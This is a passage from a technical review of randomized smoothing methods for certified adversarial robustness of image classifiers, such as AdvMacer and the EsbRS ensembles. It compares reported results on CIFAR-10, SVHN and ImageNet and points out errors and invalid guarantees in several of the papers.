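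The largest discrepancy is for SmoothMix at σ = 1.0, where the ACR is 0.626 in the 2023 paper and 0.788 in the 2025 one. SmoothMix has a plain version and a more robust one that replaces the clean image with a one-step adversarial example. The lower ACR and higher clean accuracy in the 2023 paper suggest that Liu and colleagues used the plain version. But Jeong and colleagues found a difference of only 0.022 between the two versions at σ = 0.5, so this may not explain the whole gap. With the 2025 figures, AdvMacer's lead at σ = 1.0 would shrink from 0.168 to 0.006 over SmoothMix, and from 0.036 to 0.004 over SmoothAdv.

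CAT-RS scores higher than AdvMacer at every noise level, by 0.008 to 0.021. These margins are too small to establish that CAT-RS would also score higher on other test images, but they make it doubtful that AdvMacer was the best available method when it appeared. The ImageNet results also make this doubtful, since Sun and colleagues list 1.040 for SmoothAdv and 1.071 for CAT-RS at σ = 1.0, both above AdvMacer's 0.989.

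### The case against ACR

Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using ACR. They prove that a classifier returning the same class for every input can have an arbitrarily high ACR. Every noisy copy of an image gets the same class, so on images that belong to that class, the certified radius grows without limit as the number of copies increases.

ACR grows so slowly with the number of noisy copies that this theorem matters little for the CIFAR-10 results. With 100,000 copies and ten equally common classes, a constant classifier has an ACR of about 0.38σ. To match AdvMacer's 0.794 at σ = 1.0, it would need about seven quadrillion copies per image. The problem is more realistic with two classes, where a constant classifier scores about 1.9σ, while one that is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image scores less than 1.3σ.

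Their second argument is that a method can raise its ACR by making the network more confident on easy inputs, the images it already gets right. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much to the radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76, and an input with p_A below one half adds nothing to the ACR. Sun and colleagues found this pattern in the trained networks, where the specialized methods left more images with p_A near 1 and more with p_A near 0 than noise training alone did.

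They then exploited the weakness with a method that discards the hardest training images partway through training, 42% of them at σ = 1.0, and concentrates on the rest. It achieved the highest ACR on CIFAR-10. At σ = 1.0, its clean accuracy was 42.0%, compared with 51.5% for noise training, but it certified 16.1% of images at radius 2.5, compared with 2.3% for noise training.

Sun and colleagues still accept that existing methods have improved certified accuracy at large radii, which matters to users who expect strong attacks. They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, or the whole distribution of p_A, instead of one average.

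The radius term in AdvMacer's loss ignores every image whose adversarial example the network misclassifies, and it gives heavy weight to images the network already classifies with near certainty. The cross-entropy term still covers the misclassified images. The CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5 show the same trade-off, with AdvMacer certifying fewer images than MACER at radius 0.25 (53.2% against 56.6%) and more at radius 1.5 (27.0% against 20.6%).

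### Avoiding noise training

All these methods train the base classifier on noisy images. In 2020, Salman, Sun and colleagues proposed denoised smoothing, which instead puts a denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. The certificate remains valid because the two networks together count as the base classifier.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, studied denoisers taken from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. These denoisers misjudge the noise slightly, so their output differs from the clean images the classifier was trained on. The researchers searched for noise that makes this error most harmful and trained the classifier further on the resulting images. For each radius, the table gives the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 across noise levels.

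| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training alone | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% |
| AdvMacer | 66.8% | 57.2% | 48.4% | 39.8% |
| Denoiser, classifier unchanged | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% |
| Denoiser, classifier trained further on hard noise | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

With an unchanged classifier, denoising roughly matches noise training and falls well short of AdvMacer. It overtakes AdvMacer only with further training, which loses the advantage of using an existing classifier as it is. Every noisy copy must also pass through the denoiser as well as the classifier. The studies used different sets of 500 test images, and the ACRs in the 2025 study are not comparable with AdvMacer's because they appear to average over correctly classified images only.

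*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes removing both the noise training and the repeated runs of the network. In its method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, the network processes the unaltered image once. A linear approximation then predicts how noise would change the class scores, and a formula converts the prediction into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of class probabilities. The method draws its 100,000 samples from this distribution instead of running the network on 100,000 noisy images.

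On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, Lin and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 85.4% at radius 0 and 75.2% at radius 1.0. Each image took 0.7 seconds instead of 9.8. On a Raspberry Pi 4, the time for one network fell from 691 seconds to 1.4.

These figures lack the guarantee of ordinary smoothing. The smoothing theorem needs a lower bound on how often the base classifier returns the winning class on real noisy images, but the new method bounds how often that class wins among samples from its approximation. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the predicted scores when those scores vary little. They do not bound the error of the linear approximation, which assumes small noise, and σ = 0.5 is not small.

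Their comparison suggests the error is large. When they ran ordinary smoothing on a network trained without noise, it classified only 8.4% of images correctly at radius 0, so the 85.4% figure cannot describe the smoothed classifier to which the theorem applies.

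## EsbRS: combining several networks before smoothing

AdvMacer raises p_A by changing how a single network trains. EsbRS raises it by averaging several trained networks. Each network F₁, …, F_k turns a noisy copy of the image into class probabilities, and EsbRS takes their weighted average:

H(x) = w₁F₁(x) + … + w_kF_k(x), where the weights are at least 0 and add up to 1

The class with the highest average probability gets that copy's vote, and CERTIFY counts the votes as usual. Suppose there are two classes, and three equally weighted networks give the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45. Two of the three networks favor the wrong class, but the average is 0.6, so the vote goes to the correct class.

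With fixed weights, the whole ensemble counts as one base classifier, so the radius formula carries over unchanged.

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* (Chizhou Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2020) had already introduced SWEEN, a method that smooths a weighted average of networks. SWEEN learns one set of weights from the training data and uses it for every input. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021, published at ICLR 2022) then gave the variance argument that EsbRS extends.

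### Why averaging enlarges the radius

A margin is the winning class's lead over a rival class. The classifier assigns a noisy copy to the winning class when the margin over every rival is positive, so p_A is high if the margins are large on average and vary little.

Suppose that, for some rival, no network's margin has a variance above α, and no two networks' margins have a covariance above β. Covariance measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together. The variance of an equal average of k networks contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, each divided by k², so

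Var(average margin) ≤ (kα + k(k − 1)β)/k² = β + (α − β)/k

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the limit falls from 1 for one network to 0.67 for three, and approaches 0.5 as more networks are added. It stays above 0.5 because errors that the networks share do not cancel.

Chebyshev's inequality turns this into a bound on p_A. A quantity with a positive mean e and variance v is zero or negative with a probability of at most v/e². Adding up this risk over all rival classes i gives

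p_A ≥ 1 − Σ Var(average margin over i)/e_i²

where e_i is the smallest mean margin over class i among the networks. Less variance therefore means a higher guaranteed p_A.

The bound shows the direction of the effect but not its size. With one rival, a mean margin of 1 and a variance of 0.25, it gives p_A ≥ 0.75 and a radius of 0.67σ. If the margin is normally distributed, p_A is 0.977 and the radius is 2σ.

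Horváth and colleagues derived this argument for networks that have the same architecture and training method and differ only in their random seeds. They split the variance into a part from training and a part from the input noise. A certificate depends only on the part from the input noise, because the networks are fixed after training. The bound uses both parts, so it describes a typical ensemble and may not hold for a particular one.

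Liu and colleagues extended the argument to networks trained by different methods. If such networks make less similar errors, β is lower and a mixed ensemble should do better. They reported ACRs for mixed ensembles but no measured covariances, so they did not test this explanation directly.

They also warn that averaging can increase the variance if α is below β. But α cannot be below β, because a covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, which is at most the larger variance. Averaging can still increase the variance if one network is much noisier than another. For example, if the first network's margin has a variance of 1 and its covariance with the second network's margin is 0.5, adding the second network with equal weight raises the variance whenever the second margin's variance is above 2.

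### Computing the weights

A noisy member does less harm if it has a small weight. For two networks, Liu and colleagues compute the weights that make the Chebyshev bound as high as possible:

1. Draw 10 noisy copies of the input.
2. Make 10 altered versions of each network by adding slight random noise to about 30% of its parameters. This is a cheap substitute for retraining with new seeds.
3. Run every copy through every version and estimate the variances and covariances of the margins.
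4. Choose the first network's weight, w, to minimize the sum in the bound. The second network gets 1 − w.

For rival class i, let b_i and d_i be the two networks' variances, c_i twice their covariance, and a_i = 1/e_i². The sum to minimize is

q(w) = Σ a_i[b_i w² + c_i w(1 − w) + d_i(1 − w)²]

Multiplying this out gives q(w) = Aw² + Bw + C, with

A = Σ a_i(b_i − c_i + d_i), B = Σ a_i(c_i − 2d_i), C = Σ a_i d_i

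The minimum is at w = −B/(2A), or at the nearer of 0 and 1 if that value lies outside [0, 1]. The paper instead prints +c_i in A and −(c_i + 2d_i) in B, which reverses the sign of the covariance.

With one rival class, variances of 1 and 2, and a covariance of 0.5, the correct weight for the first network is 0.75, but the printed formula gives 0.625. The variance of the average margin is then 0.875 with the correct weight, 0.906 with the printed one and 1.0 with equal weights. When the covariance is positive, the slip makes the weights more equal, which loses part of the benefit. The paper does not show whether the code behind the experiments contains the same slip.

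Even the correct weights are optimal only for the bound, which uses the smaller mean margin for both networks. If the two networks in the example have normally distributed margins with means of 1 and 3, a weight of 0.75 on the first gives a radius of 1.60σ, while the second network alone gives 2.12σ.

Finding the ensemble weights is a convex problem, because the objective is a sum of variances with positive coefficients and the variance of a weighted average is a convex function of the weights. Standard quadratic programming software can solve it for many networks. Liu and colleagues leave larger ensembles to future work because they consider the problem non-convex and therefore intractable. Chizhou Liu and colleagues had noted that fitting SWEEN's weights is also a convex problem if the loss function is convex.

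### Weights that change with the input

A more serious problem is that the algorithm computes new weights for every input. The smoothing theorem assumes that the same base classifier handles x and every altered input x + δ, but changing the weights changes the base classifier. A certificate at x shows that the ensemble with x's weights would keep its answer at x + δ, but the system would use other weights there.

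In an extreme case, one network labels every image "cat" and the other labels every image "dog". If the first gets all the weight at x and the second gets all of it at x + δ, the prediction changes, even though CERTIFY would return its largest possible radius at x. In practice, the weights may change much less between similar images, but Liu and colleagues do not prove a limit on the change.

The theorem would still apply if a fixed rule set the weights separately for each noisy copy, because the rule and the networks together would form one base classifier. The max-margin ensemble of Zhuolin Yang and colleagues works this way. For each copy, it uses the prediction of the network whose top class has the largest lead over the second. Setting the weights for each copy with the EsbRS algorithm would take about 20 million extra network runs per image, compared with 200,000 for ordinary certification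 of two networks. The reported certification time rises by less than half, which suggests that EsbRS calculates the weights once per image.

The algorithm also takes the image's correct label as an input, so the label can influence the weights during testing. In deployment, the predicted class could replace the correct label.

Fixed weights avoid both problems. The algorithm handles only two networks, so the three-network ensembles, which produced the paper's best results, presumably used equal weights.

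A similar difficulty arises when the noise level varies with the input. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) showed that several methods of this kind had no valid guarantee. They also calculated that, for a CIFAR-10 image with p_A = 0.999, the standard worst-case argument cannot certify any nearby point whose noise level is more than 4.7% lower. In high dimensions, even a small difference in σ leaves the two clouds of noisy copies with little overlap.

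*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) gives a sound way around this limit. A first smoothed model chooses the noise level from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and CERTIFY gives a radius within which that choice stays the same. A second smoothed model classifies the image at the chosen noise level and gets its own radius. The final certificate is the smaller of the two radii, and the two chances of error are added together. The researchers also formalized their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

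Their theorem allows a different network for each noise level, so the first model can also select among networks. The same approach could make it sound to change the ensemble weights, if the first model chose from a few fixed sets. The extra model slows certification, which took 22.6 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 instead of 14.1.

### Results

The table gives the ACRs that Liu and colleagues report for single networks and ensembles.

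| Ensemble | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 | SVHN, σ = 0.25 | SVHN, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 AdvMacer (no ensemble) | 0.554 | 0.742 | 0.794 | 0.569 | 0.572 |
| 3 AdvMacer | 0.583 | 0.772 | 0.805 | 0.582 | 0.588 |
| 3 SmoothAdv | 0.576 | 0.777 | 0.801 | 0.578 | 0.573 |
| 1 AdvMacer + 2 SmoothAdv | 0.572 | 0.783 | 0.810 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| 2 AdvMacer + 1 SmoothAdv | not listed | not listed | not listed | 0.582 | 0.583 |
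| 2 AdvMacer + 1 MACER | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.801 | 0.570 | 0.564 |
| 1 AdvMacer + 2 MACER | 0.570 | 0.723 | 0.760 | 0.559 | 0.551 |

The best CIFAR-10 ensembles score 0.583, 0.783 and 0.810. The paper reports gains of 15% over MACER (0.783 against 0.682) and 8% over SmoothAdv (0.583 against 0.541), but both figures compare a three-network ensemble with a single network. The three ensembles score 5.2%, 5.5% and 2.0% higher than a single AdvMacer network.

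Mixing training methods has no consistent advantage. The best mixed ensemble beats an ensemble of three AdvMacer networks in two of the five settings, ties in one and loses in two. The two wins are by 0.011 and 0.005, on 500 test images. Six of the ten ensembles that include MACER score below a single AdvMacer network. Including MACER networks does raise clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, where an ensemble of one AdvMacer and two MACER networks reaches 65.0%, compared with 58.4% for AdvMacer alone.

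Horváth and colleagues had also tried mixing methods, on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25. Combining SmoothAdv and Consistency scored 0.572, compared with 0.546 for the better of the two alone, and adding MACER lowered the score to 0.567. They concluded that mixing methods helps less than combining similar networks, because weak members worsen the results of strong ones. The comparison was uneven, since their ensembles of similar networks had ten members and the mixed ones had two or three. Liu and colleagues present their own results as a counterexample, but the counterexample comes from the two higher noise levels. At σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, they also found that similar networks did better.

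They tested the computed weights only on pairs of AdvMacer networks, on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25.

| Method | ACR | Clean accuracy | Certification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.554 | 76.0% | 8.9 s |
| Two networks, equal weights | 0.572 | 76.0% | 18.0 s |
| Two networks, max-margin | 0.567 | 75.4% | 19.6 s |
| Two networks, computed weights | 0.576 | 76.6% | 26.3 s |

The paper credits the computed weights with a gain of up to 4%, but equal weights already provide 3.2%. Clean accuracy differs by three images. A third network would be a better use of the extra time. Three AdvMacer networks with equal weights score 0.583 and should take about 27 seconds, three times as long as one.

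Other work also gives little reason to prefer unequal weights. Horváth and colleagues used separate data to learn weights for ten networks and got slightly lower ACRs than with equal weights (0.538 against 0.541 for noise-trained networks, and 0.579 against 0.583 for networks trained with Consistency).

*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) weights each network in proportion to its certified accuracy on validation images, then keeps the weights fixed so that the smoothing theorem applies. With five networks at σ = 1.0, CEAR certified 20% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.0, compared with 16% for SWEEN and 11% for a single network. CEAR also trains its networks with varying amounts of noise. Without that variation, the same weighting certified only 15%, so the weights do not explain the lead over SWEEN.

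### The cost of an ensemble and ways to reduce it

Liu and colleagues call EsbRS training-free, which is true only if the networks already exist. Training three AdvMacer networks for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25 takes 46.5 hours, compared with 15.5 for one. Each prediction and certificate also takes about three times as long.

The same computing time could instead be used for more noisy copies. Horváth and colleagues compared ten networks on 100,000 copies with one network on a million. For noise-trained networks at σ = 0.5, the ensemble had an ACR of 0.648 and the single network 0.552. For Consistency, the ACRs were almost equal, at 0.756 and 0.752. The extra copies helped mainly by raising the maximum radius that could be certified. The ensemble certified more images at every radius that can be certified with 100,000 copies.

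Most of the benefit comes from the first three to five networks, and these can be small. An ensemble of three noise-trained 20-layer networks outperformed a single 110-layer one while using 47% as many parameters.

Horváth and colleagues also found two ways to certify faster. The first, adaptive sampling, works when the user only needs to know whether an image is safe at a chosen radius. It starts with 100 noisy copies and tries fresh batches of 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 only if the answer is still unclear. Each batch must meet a stricter confidence level, so the total chance of a false certificate stays at 0.1%. This method cannot produce an ACR, which requires the full radius of every image.

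The second stops running the ensemble on a noisy copy once the first few networks agree. The stopping rule is the same for every copy, so the certificate remains valid. With ten Consistency networks at σ = 0.25, stopping when the first two agreed made certification 3.25 times as fast and lowered the ACR only from 0.583 to 0.576. Requiring the first five to agree made certification 1.6 times as fast without reducing accuracy.

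Together, the two methods certified ten networks 10 to 67 times as fast as the standard procedure, with the largest speedups at small radii. Certifying all ten therefore took no longer than certifying one network with the standard procedure.

Networks can also share most of their layers. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *On Multi-Head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, attached five small classifiers to one common network. Certifying an image took 30.3 seconds, compared with 91.3 for five separate networks and 17.3 for one. The five classifiers train together, so unlike EsbRS, this approach cannot combine existing networks.

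Reducing computation further requires a weaker guarantee. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces most certificates with a test that takes little computation, such as whether the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. Zargarbashi et al. set the threshold on a sample of unlabelled images so that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs pass the test even though an attack has changed the prediction.

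They tried this on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14. Ordinary smoothing, with 2,000 network runs per image, certified 70% of images. The quick test approved 56% with 51 runs, 50 of them to choose the predicted class. Applying ordinary smoothing to the images that failed raised the share to 72%, with an average of 829 runs. The 5% limit applies to the average over all inputs, so the errors could still concentrate in one class or kind of image.
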